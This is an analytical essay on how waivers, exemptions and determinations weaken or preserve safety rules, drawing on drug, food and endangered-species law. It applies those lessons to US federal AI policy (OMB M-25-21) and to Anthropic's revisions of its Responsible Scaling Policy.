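# Exceptions to AI safety rules: what waivers in environmental and drug regulation teach

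## What waivers, variances and exemptions are, and the two ways they fail

An exception to a safety rule lawfully allows someone to do less than the rule requires, or to do it later. Exceptions are common throughout the regulation of pollution and medicines. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021) collects examples from across US federal law. The Clean Air Act of 1970 imposed certain duties to cut pollution on new or heavily modified plants but exempted existing plants. In 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines may go on sale, authorised coronavirus tests and treatments on an emergency basis.

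Governments and companies now write safety rules for artificial intelligence, and these rules also have exceptions, most only a few years old. Environmental and drug regulators have had decades to learn which exceptions stay small and which grow until the rule rarely applies. Anyone drafting an exception to an AI rule has little evidence besides the experience of these regulators.

### The terms

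To see how the main kinds of exception differ, suppose a rule requires developers to have each powerful AI model tested by an independent laboratory for ninety days before release, to find out whether it can help an attacker break into computer networks. A model is presumed to be powerful if it was trained with more than a stated amount of computing power.

| Term | Meaning | Under the testing rule |
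|---|---|---|
| Waiver | A decision that a named party or system need not meet one or more requirements of a rule that covers it | The regulator lets one developer release its model untested, because hospitals under cyberattack need the model's help at once |
| Variance | A substitute requirement, usually weaker, for a party that cannot meet the general one | A model runs only on a classified network that no outside laboratory may enter, so its developer tests it for thirty days while a government inspector watches |
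| Exemption | A release from a rule for a party or a whole class, written into the rule or granted under it | The rule leaves out models that universities use only for research |
| Extension | Extra time to comply, with the requirement itself unchanged | Every laboratory is full, so a developer may release in March and finish the ninety-day test by September |
| Determination | A recorded finding that a system falls outside a rule, despite a presumption that the rule covers it | A weather-forecasting model passes the computing threshold but cannot write code, and the regulator records that it is not "powerful" in the rule's sense |
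| Sunset | A date on which an exception, or the rule itself, ends unless someone acts to renew it | The university exemption ends after three years unless the legislature renews it |
| Recertification | A periodic decision, on current evidence, that an exception is still justified | Each year the regulator decides afresh whether the classified-network variance should continue |

A waiver and a determination can both leave an untested model on the market, but they rest on different claims. An official who grants a waiver accepts that the rule covers the model, and so has to explain why releasing it untested is still acceptable. With a determination, the official says the rule was never meant for this model, and if that is wrong, probably nobody is looking for the danger. A developer can avoid needing either through upstream reclassification, which means moving a system into a category the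 rule does not cover. The boundary of that category can therefore matter a great deal. In August 2026, for example, the US government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the class of uses needing extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

An exception with a sunset ends even if everyone forgets about it, but one that only has to be recertified may continue if the official misses the review.

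Statutes do not stick to these definitions. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work and recommends improvements, uses "waiver" when Congress has expressly authorised an agency to excuse someone and "exemption" when that authority is only implied (*Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions*, 2017). Coglianese and colleagues call all these arrangements "unrules" and sort them by reach and timing. Lawmakers write "carveouts" into a rule for everyone who fits a description, while officials grant "dispensations" case by case once the rule exists. A dispensation can be unwritten, as when an agency declines to enforce a rule against a particular company.

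### Why rules have exceptions, and why critics distrust them

Rule-makers include exceptions because they write general rules before they have seen the cases. Emergencies can make compliance impossible. A company may also have found another way to reach the rule's goal. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, has excused drone operators from parts of its rules when they showed that a different method was just as safe. A rule written for one purpose can also obstruct another. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages the radio spectrum, let Google run a radar motion sensor above the usual power limit, partly because touch-free controls would help people with impaired movement or speech. It did so after finding little risk of interference with other users.

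In *Government by Waiver*, the legal scholar Richard Epstein (2011) argues against governing this way. He compares a regulator to the only stagecoach company in a town, which the law required to treat customers alike because they had nowhere else to go. A regulator is also a monopolist, so he thinks it should waive a condition for everyone in the same position or for no one. An official bound by this rule can hurt enemies only by hurting friends as well. If officials can excuse companies one at a time, companies lose that protection, and their survival can depend on staying in officials' favour.

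Epstein adds that officials can demand something in return for waiving a rule. A city may drop its demand for low-rent flats if the developer pays for a school. The FDA may relax one requirement for a drug company that accepts conditions found nowhere in the statute. Companies seldom sue, because a lawsuit takes longer than they can wait and the same agency will rule on their next application. His main example is the US health-care law of 2010. By early March 2011 the health department had granted 1,040 one-year waivers to organisations offering very basic health plans, covering more than two million people in total. Epstein asks what happened to employers that lacked the staff to apply or the connections to be heard.

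His example also supports allowing waivers. By his account, strict enforcement could have put those plans out of business and left their members uninsured or on public programmes. He grants that in a large society "there will always be hard cases calling for exceptions". Coglianese and colleagues describe another harm of rigid rules: when an agency punishes people who tried in good faith to comply and could not, the rule loses legitimacy and everyone else complies less. Epstein's remedy, a much smaller state, does not help someone who has already concluded that a particular danger needs a rule. The duty of equal treatment is more useful, because a drafter can write it into any waiver clause.

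Critics of exceptions have many cases to cite. Coglianese and colleagues describe a hardship waiver from renewable-fuel requirements that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) granted in 2018 to a refinery owned by the investor Carl Icahn, who had advised President Trump on regulation. The statute reserved such waivers for small refineries, and Icahn's was large. The public learned of the decision through a leak to the press. Officials can also use exceptions to deregulate without a vote of the legislature. In 2017 Trump ordered agencies to waive, defer or delay what they could of the same 2010 health-care law. He also wanted Congress to repeal the law, but it did not.

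Broad waiver powers make this easier. The FCC may waive any of its own rules for "good cause". In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer power to waive any requirement in its AI policy, including prohibitions on particular uses. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reported that experts were alarmed.

### How common exceptions are, and how lightly the law constrains them

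Until *Unrules*, nobody had measured exceptions systematically across federal law. Earlier researchers had measured the burden of regulation by counting words that impose duties ("shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required"). Coglianese and colleagues repeated that count and also counted five words that lift duties ("waive", "exclude", "except", "exempt" and "variance"). Two legally trained readers checked 150 of the words in context and found that 95% were used as the method assumed.

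The 2017 Code of Federal Regulations, which holds the rules in force, contained 241,225 words lifting duties and 1,429,897 imposing them, a ratio of 1 to 5.9. The ratio was 1 to 5.1 in the 2016 *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, and 1 to 6.5 in the statutes of Congress. Of 1,210 rules with the largest economic effects, 84% contained at least one word lifting a duty. Tax regulations had the highest ratio, about 1 to 3.

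The paper argues that these figures understate how far the law lifts obligations, since one clause saying that an official "may waive" a chapter can undo hundreds of "musts". But "except" alone accounts for half of the words that lift obligations in the Code, so the ratio mostly reflects limits that drafters wrote into rules from the start. It is a poor measure of how often officials excuse a particular company. A separate search, which comes closer to measuring that, found that agencies published an average of 567 notices of waivers or exemptions a year in the *Federal Register* from 1979 to 2016, about one for every six final rules, although the law seldom requires them to publish such notices.

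For anyone designing an exception, the more important finding is that the law controls exceptions less tightly than duties. An agency that wants to impose a duty must normally publish a proposal and take comments, and if the expected cost reaches $100 million a year, it must also send the White House an analysis. An amendment that saves companies the same amount by exempting them gets far less scrutiny. Individual waivers often have no set procedure. In a sample of 75 waiver provisions from statutes and 75 from regulations, only 15% and 20%, respectively, required any disclosure, and an online search found nothing for more than half.

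Agencies also have less reason to obey a publication duty when they lift an obligation than when they impose one. A court will not enforce an unpublished rule, so an agency that wants its rule to bind has to publish it. A waiver works even if it is unpublished, because the agency only has to refrain from enforcing the rule against the company.

Courts rarely correct this imbalance. A company can nearly always sue over a new duty, but it has no wish to challenge a waiver it has received. A member of the public who objects to the waiver must first show a particular injury, which is hard when the harm is spread thinly over millions of people. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, courts have also presumed that they may not review an agency's decision not to enforce. Courts do strike down some waivers, and competitors of the favoured company have better prospects than the public, but challenging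 a waiver is still much harder than challenging a duty.

ACUS had addressed part of this problem in 2017, in nine recommendations to federal agencies. It advised them to:

- consider letting companies apply by showing that they will achieve the rule's purpose another way;
- write rules so that waivers are not routinely necessary, and consider revising a rule after granting many similar ones;
- set standards and procedures for waivers, and make them public;
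- treat similar applicants alike, and state how long each waiver lasts;
- consider inviting public comment, both on the standards and on individual waivers;
- explain each decision in writing and publish the explanation where practicable.

The advice on equal treatment addresses Epstein's main complaint, but the rest is mild. Most items are only that agencies "consider" or "endeavor" to do something. Agencies may state an indefinite duration for a waiver, and no item provides for a later check that the waiver is still justified. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2017) makes clear that the recommendations are not binding.

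### The AI rules

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo known as M-25-21, to govern federal agencies' own use of AI. It requires testing, impact assessment and monitoring for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, a step ACUS did not recommend.

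The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. It exempts whole classes of systems, including military systems and those built only for scientific research. For exceptional reasons such as public security, national authorities may also allow a high-risk system into service before the usual assessment.

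M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. For those, OMB refers agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The directive's 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

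AI companies have written their own safety frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a company intends to have in place when a model reaches them. Because each company can revise its own framework, it may never need to grant itself a waiver.

### Rot and freeze

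Exceptions fail in two opposite ways. The first, rot, happens when exceptions accumulate and renew by default until they displace the rule. Each one tends to look reasonable when an official grants it, because the applicant's hardship is visible and immediate, while the harm to the public is scattered and comes later. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, investigators found that officials had come to routinely grant deepwater drillers exemptions, mostly from tests of the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal an out-of-control well.

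Medical devices show how far an exception can displace the rule. American law lets a device skip full FDA review if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already approved, and by 2011 only about 1% of devices were entering the market through the full process. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, has called the shorter route a little loophole that became the rule. Coglianese and colleagues note that devices from this route accounted for 70% of recalls of high-risk devices between 2005 and 2009. That share shows how much of the risk now passes through what began as an exception, but it does not by itself show that the shorter route is more dangerous, since so few devices take the full one.

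Freeze is the failure in which a rule has no usable exception, so people ignore it, bypass it, leave it out of date or abandon it. Suppose every laboratory able to run the hypothetical ninety-day test is booked for a year, and the rule allows no extension. Some developers release their models anyway. The regulator fines nobody because it is unwilling to fine the whole industry, and the developers who waited decide that waiting was a mistake.

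The safeguards against rot can cause freeze. Narrow grounds, short terms and heavy demands for evidence keep exceptions from piling up, but if an application takes longer to prepare than the model stays on the market, the exception is of no practical use. A low count of waivers doesn't show whether a rule suffers from freeze, since it can mean either that everyone complies or that nobody finds a waiver worth requesting.

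## What happens to a rule that has no usable exception

Since 1958, American food law has contained a rule that allows no exceptions. Such a rule looks stricter than one that allows them, and there is now a long record to check this against.

### The Delaney Clause

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 required companies to show that a new additive was safe before they sold it. The FDA took "safe" to mean a reasonable certainty of no harm. *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (Regulation, 1985) points out that this has never meant zero risk. But the amendment's Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney, bars the FDA from approving an additive once a sound test shows that it causes cancer in people or animals, no matter how little of it people eat or how useful it is. Congress passed a matching clause for colourings in 1960.

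Scientists in the 1950s could not say what dose of a carcinogen was harmless, and they knew of few carcinogens, so a flat ban seemed prudent and not very burdensome. It became more burdensome as laboratories tested more substances, often by feeding animals very large doses, and as chemists learned to detect smaller traces in food.

The first big conflict was over saccharin. On 9 March 1977, the FDA announced that a Canadian government study had confirmed that the sweetener caused cancer in rats, and that it must therefore ban saccharin from food (Merrill 1978, *Regulating Carcinogens in Food*). The public was incredulous. Saccharin was then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, and many diabetics relied on it. FDA officials replied that the law gave them no choice, according to American Heritage. In April they offered to let companies sell saccharin as tablets or powder,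 which they would treat as a drug so that the clause would not apply. Congress was not satisfied and suspended the ban for 18 months, requiring a warning label instead. It renewed the suspension repeatedly until the FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991. In 2000 government scientists took saccharin off their list of suspected carcinogens, because the rats' tumours came from a mechanism that people do not share, and Congress dropped the label.

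Congress was probably right to allow saccharin, but it had to pass a special law to do so. The FDA could not itself weigh the evidence, or ban saccharin from soft drinks while keeping it available to diabetics.

In the 1980s the agency tried to read an exception for trivial risks into the clause. It approved two colourings, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, after estimating that their lifetime cancer risks were at most 1 in 19 billion and 1 in 9 million, respectively. It argued that Congress could not have meant to ban trivial risks. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court struck down the approvals "with some reluctance", ruling that the clause allowed no such exception. In 1992 another appeals court ruled the same way against the EPA on four pesticides in *Les v. Reilly*.

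The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) explains how pesticides came indirectly under the Delaney clause. The EPA set limits for residues on raw crops by weighing risks against benefits. If processing concentrated a residue above the raw limit, as can happen when tomatoes are made into paste, the law treated the residue as a food additive and the ban on carcinogens applied. The council called the result the Delaney Paradox. Older pesticides, licensed before modern cancer tests, stayed on the market, while the EPA might have to refuse a newer one with a very small cancer risk, even if farmers would have used it in place of something worse.

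Congress ended the paradox in 1996 by removing pesticide residues from the clause. The ban still covers other additives and colourings, although several newspapers reported that Congress had abolished the clause, a description the lawyer Jim Turner disputed. Congress set a single standard for pesticides in raw and processed food, a reasonable certainty of no harm, and told the EPA to re-examine every existing limit within ten years. The new standard tolerates some risk, but it also covered the old pesticides, which the absolute ban had mostly not affected.

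Red No. 3, a dye that makes sweets and cocktail cherries bright red, shows how an agency can put off enforcing a rule when it is reluctant to apply it but cannot grant an exception. In April 1989 the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, told a House subcommittee that the dye was "safe" if one allowed for trivial risks, but that a rigid reading of the law seemed to forbid it. He called this a "terrible problem", according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA's Young on Delaney*. The next year the FDA banned the dye in cosmetics because it had caused cancer in male rats, but still allowed it in food. The agency revoked permission for food and swallowed medicines in January 2025, after consumer groups petitioned, and gave food companies until January 2027 to comply. It said at the same time that the dye did not cause cancer in people the way it did in rats.

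For 35 years, then, Americans could eat a dye that they could not put on their skin. The FDA had in effect granted an exception by doing nothing. No company had to apply for it or supply evidence, and it had no end date.

Congress could have written the Delaney Clause with an exception that inspectors can check, as it did for animal drugs and feed in 1962. That version lets farmers give livestock a carcinogen if approved test methods find no residue in the meat, as *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* explains. If tests do find residue, the permission no longer applies. After tests kept finding residues of the growth hormone DES in beef, the FDA withdrew approval for its use in livestock in 1979.

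### The Endangered Species Act

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids federal agencies to carry out, fund or authorise anything likely to jeopardise a protected species. The original act made no exception for projects that could not avoid such harm. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, had almost finished the Tellico Dam when biologists found a small fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river the dam would flood. In *TVA v. Hill*, in June 1978, the Supreme Court barred the TVA from completing the dam. Congress had spent more than $100 million on it, but the court concluded that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost".

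Congress created an exception within five months by setting up the Endangered Species Committee, soon known as the God Squad, with six senior federal officials and one member from each affected state. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), to grant an exemption the committee must find that the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, that it matters to the region or the nation, and that the applicant has acted in good faith. The committee must also order measures to limit the harm.

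At its first meeting, in January 1979, the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Its members thought the dam was a poor investment even with most of the money already spent. They did exempt a dam in Wyoming, on conditions that protected whooping cranes downstream. That September, Congress overruled the committee on Tellico with a few lines in a spending bill, and the TVA filled the reservoir. The dam's supporters had gone around a careful procedure that produced a reasoned refusal, so giving a rule an exception does not guarantee that powerful people will use it.

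The committee granted one more exemption in 1992, for some timber sales in the Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lives, and then none for 34 years. The Act kept working because agencies settled most conflicts much earlier. An agency whose project might harm a protected species must consult government biologists. If they expect the project to jeopardise the species, they have to identify any alternative that would avoid this, such as building in a different season or changing the flow of water from a dam. The agency then changes its project, which leaves the prohibition intact. The biologists also state how many animals the project may incidentally harm, and killing that many is then lawful. Since 1982 private landowners have also been able to get permits for incidental harm if they commit to a conservation plan.

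In a 2015 paper, Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service had recorded since January 2008. They found no project that the service had stopped or extensively altered by finding that it would jeopardise a species or ruin its habitat. This result is consistent with two explanations. The threat of an absolute prohibition may persuade agencies to remove the harm from their plans before the formal finding, or officials may avoid making findings that would provoke a dispute.

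The exemption process changed in 2026. In January 2025 President Trump had ordered the committee to meet at least every three months to look for obstacles to energy projects, even if nobody had applied for an exemption. It did not meet until 31 March 2026, when it took 15 minutes to exempt oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico, according to an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation (2026). Brown (2026) reported in *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the committee that environmentalists' lawsuits threatened energy supplies while the United States was at war with Iran.

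Officials could move so fast because they used a different clause that no administration had invoked before. Under that clause, the committee "shall" grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds one necessary for national security. The Congressional Research Service notes that the text leaves unclear whether the usual procedure also applies. The request would probably have failed the usual tests. They require a finding that no reasonable alternative exists, and oil companies were already operating under alternatives that the government's fisheries biologists had set in 2025, including steps to stop ships from striking the Rice's whale, a species with an estimated 51 animals left.

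Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp (2026), in *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections*, called this the broadest exemption in the law's history. The exemption has no fixed end date and covers existing leases and any that the government issues through 2029. Activity on a lease can last 40 years. In June a judge dismissed a lawsuit over the biologists' 2025 analysis because the exemption had made the dispute moot, as Farah (2026) reported in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*. Other suits challenge the exemption itself.

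Congress wrote the strict route and the easy one into the same statute in 1978. A drafter who makes the main exception very hard to get should expect applicants to look for another, and the strictness of the rule then depends on the easiest way to avoid it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Some AI companies have tried to bind themselves with rules of this kind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards, and assigned models to them according to how dangerous their capabilities were. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. In a footnote, it said that another company's dangerous model "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic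 risk. But it also said it might loosen the limits in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments, if for example a rogue state were racing towards catastrophe.

The policy had no provision for smaller problems. After a year Anthropic reviewed its compliance and listed a few lapses in its log of policy updates (2026). In one, it had finished a set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. An extension clause could have covered the delay. Instead, Anthropic recorded a shortfall and lengthened the interval to six months for all later tests, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work. It concluded that its policies needed "more flexibility".

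Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) set out what the company would do if it could not meet a required standard at once. It could use quicker interim measures if they gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), and it would not train an equally capable model until the company's security was adequate. A footnote now also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world, a justification the company had rejected in 2023.

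The same version narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first put that standard into force later that month. It argued that the dangers in question did not require protection against insiders, and it may have been right. Either way, it needed no waiver because it had changed the standard beforehand.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The table shows how the promise changed.

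| Version | What Anthropic said it would do if safeguards fell short | When it could do less |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | In an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Use equivalent interim measures, or withdraw the model or delete its weights; "pause training" of equally capable models | If a rival pressed ahead without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk |
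| 3.0 (February 2026) | Pursue its own plans, and recommend stronger measures for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | The stronger measures bind it only in stated circumstances |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, adding that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in version 3.0 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps two firm promises to delay models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will hold such a model back until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies when even one close competitor is careless, which is the situation the company cites as its reason for changing the policy.

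Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that stronger models had appeared before they ended. Second, governments had done less than the company had hoped. Third, the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

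The company also argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. In version 3.0 of the policy (2026), Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the rule before having to decide whether to obey it at the higher levels.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some decided that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so in a narrow sense it did not break its word. I still think the critics have the stronger argument on one point. If Anthropic meant its promise to depend on its rivals, it could have said so in 2023, but it wrote the opposite. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They would rather a company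 be honest about what it can do than make commitments it will not keep, though they worry that other developers will now weaken their own commitments.

Then Anthropic paused, though no rule required it. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, no incident had prompted the decision, and the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. This suggests that a company can pause alone for a while without frightening investors, but six weeks is too short to show much about whether it could afford to stop for a year.

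A voluntary pause is harder to check than a promised one. News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had stopped. Nolan wrote that it had delayed training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delayed release. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but outsiders cannot tell what would satisfy it. Amodei wants binding rules from government, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called for legislation to limit the speed at which AI systems build their successors.

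### When a rule without exceptions is stricter

The Delaney Clause restricted Orange No. 17 more than a flexible rule would have, and the dye left the market. For saccharin, the clause ended up weaker than the partial ban the FDA had offered, and for pesticides it protected some of the older and more dangerous products. The wording was equally absolute in all three cases, so it cannot alone explain the different results.

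Absolute rules have advantages. An official who cannot grant exceptions has no favours to sell, which removes Epstein's main worry about waivers. Companies have little reason to lobby the official or hire experts to argue that their products carry a one-in-a-billion risk. Compliance is also easier to check, because whether an additive caused tumours in a well-run study is a narrower question than whether its benefits justify its dangers, and a court can answer it without trusting the agency's estimates. If one wrongly granted exception could cause a catastrophe, it can be worth refusing many harmless requests to avoid granting a dangerous one.

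A firm rule also changes what people do before anyone breaks it. Anthropic says its original policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because it could not launch its stronger models without them. Food companies presumably dropped many additives that failed animal tests without telling the FDA. Such cases leave little trace, while the fight over saccharin was widely reported, so the public record probably makes the Delaney Clause look worse than it was.

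These advantages depend on people being able to comply without great hardship. Cosmetics companies could replace Orange No. 17 with another dye, and few voters noticed, but diabetics had no substitute for saccharin. Anthropic likewise met its 2025 safeguards at what it called reasonable cost, but gave up its promise when it foresaw standards that nobody knew how to meet. A company can always obey a pause rule in theory, by stopping, but if it expects to stop indefinitely while its rivals continue, it has a strong reason to change the rule first.

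The condition that triggers a rule also has to keep its meaning. "Causes cancer in animals" came to cover far more substances than Congress had in mind in 1958. The problem with Anthropic's thresholds was different: its staff could not tell whether a model had crossed them. Someone has to make a judgement every time such a rule applies, so it is no longer easy to check, even if its wording sounds absolute.

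An absolute rule that its author can easily rewrite is closer to a statement of intent, so it also matters how hard the rule is to change. Congress took 38 years to free pesticides from the Delaney Clause because doing so required a new statute. Anthropic's board can amend its policy after consulting a trust that the company set up to help oversee it. California now requires large developers to publish and justify such changes, but it does not stop them. OpenAI says it may adjust its own safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

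A ban on giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons would meet most of these criteria. Armed forces can comply by leaving the decision with people, and the ban's meaning will not change as models improve, although rival states would struggle to verify compliance. A law that forbade training any model until its developer could keep out the best-funded intelligence services would do badly, because no company can yet meet that standard alone. If legislators want such a law anyway, they need to specify what developers must do until they can comply, or each developer will decide that for itself.

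## Deciding whether the rule applies at all

A federal agency does not need a waiver to run an AI system without the safeguards in M-25-21 if the system is not "high-impact". The agency itself decides whether the system is high-impact, before the question of a waiver comes up. If it makes a mistake or interprets the term to suit itself, the system loses all of those safeguards at once.

### How a use of AI comes to be "high-impact"

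OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include controlling traffic, diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, estimating whether a prisoner will reoffend, detecting fraud against government programmes and screening people for federal jobs. A use outside the list is also high-impact if it meets the definition.

Most disputes about that definition concern whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision, a phrase that OMB does not explain further. Because OMB wrote "a" rather than "the", a decision can presumably have several principal bases. OMB also says that a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. In a footnote, however, it says that AI can be part of a decision process in one of the listed fields without its output being a principal basis for the result.

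Suppose an agency receives 500 applications for a job and an AI system ranks them. An official carefully reads the top 20 and picks three people to interview. She can truthfully say she chose those three based on her own reading of their files, but nobody read the other 480 applications, which were rejected solely because of their ranking.

The phrase "principal basis" appeared before M-25-21, in the definition in the Biden administration's memo M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Just Security complained that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was already reading that definition narrowly. But in 2024 agencies also had to report listed uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) explains. OMB has since replaced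 those words with "principal basis" in the introduction to the list. An agency can now argue that a use in a listed field was never presumed high-impact, and that it doesn't have to give anyone an explanation.

An agency may accept that the presumption applies to a particular use of AI but think that the use does not meet the definition. In that case, "an appropriate agency official" explains why in a written determination and notifies the chief AI officer, who can overturn the determination at any time and must show it to OMB on request.

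OMB also exempts pilot programmes "of limited scale and duration", without saying how large or how long. The chief AI officer must certify each pilot, the people affected should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. *Who Governs Government AI* (Langevin, 2026) identifies this exemption as new in M-25-21. The exemption could cover a lot of federal AI, since Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were pilots or not yet deployed.

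### What each way out costs

| | Determination | Pilot exemption | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | "An appropriate agency official" | The chief AI officer | The chief AI officer, who may not delegate the decision |
| What the agency must show | The use does not meet the definition of high-impact | The pilot is small and short | One of OMB's grounds for a waiver, supported by a risk assessment of the specific system |
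| What the agency may skip | Every safeguard | Every safeguard that is not practicable | Only the safeguards named in the waiver |
| Report to OMB | On request | An entry in the yearly inventory of AI uses | Within 30 days, with evidence |
| Later review | None scheduled | None scheduled | Every year |

An official whose system cannot pass its tests before a deadline therefore gets more from a determination than from a waiver, and a determination takes less work and can be signed by a more junior official. M-25-21 directs agencies to publish a summary of each determination and each waiver, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set up a form and a deadline for waivers only. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) had included questions about both. The 2025 guidance also requires agencies to describe their safeguards only for deployed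 uses that they class as high-impact, so a determination removes the duty to describe safeguards as well as the duty to test.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, provides templates for both waivers and determinations in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). The waiver template covers which safeguards will stay in place, how far the waiver extends and how long it lasts. The determination template calls for a description of the workflow, a ticked box and a "concise explanation".

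OPM's advice that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact rests on its reading of "principal basis". In its view, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on that. OPM applies this even to systems that score and rank candidates, if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. But it tells agencies to treat the use as high-impact where officials merely approve what the AI produced, whatever the written procedure says.

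That test is sensible for an agency whose staff have time to read the files. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). OPM's template provides for a reassessment if audits show that the reviews are not working, but it sets no schedule for the audits.

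Agencies have determined that a use is not high-impact far more often than they have waived the rule. In autumn 2025, FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found no agency that confirmed having granted a waiver, while agencies' inventories for that year listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. A broad list of presumed high-impact uses will always include many harmless systems, so the gap does not prove that agencies are dodging the rule. How they reached individual determinations is better evidence of whether they are.

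### How agencies have applied the test

The DHS inventory of January 2026 contained 51 active uses classed as high-impact and 46 that the department had presumed to be high-impact but determined were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool built with technology from the data company Palantir. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses it to pull information from criminal records and warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool produces only tidied-up addresses, which are not a principal basis for any decision. But those addresses can determine which homes officers visit.

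Two DHS agencies read the test in opposite ways. Brookings found that ICE marked a presumed use as not high-impact whenever its output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) marked such uses as high-impact, while noting that the output was not the "sole basis". CBP's reading fits the memo better, since something can be a principal reason for a decision without being the only one. As a result, the duties for two similar systems could differ depending on which agency ran them.

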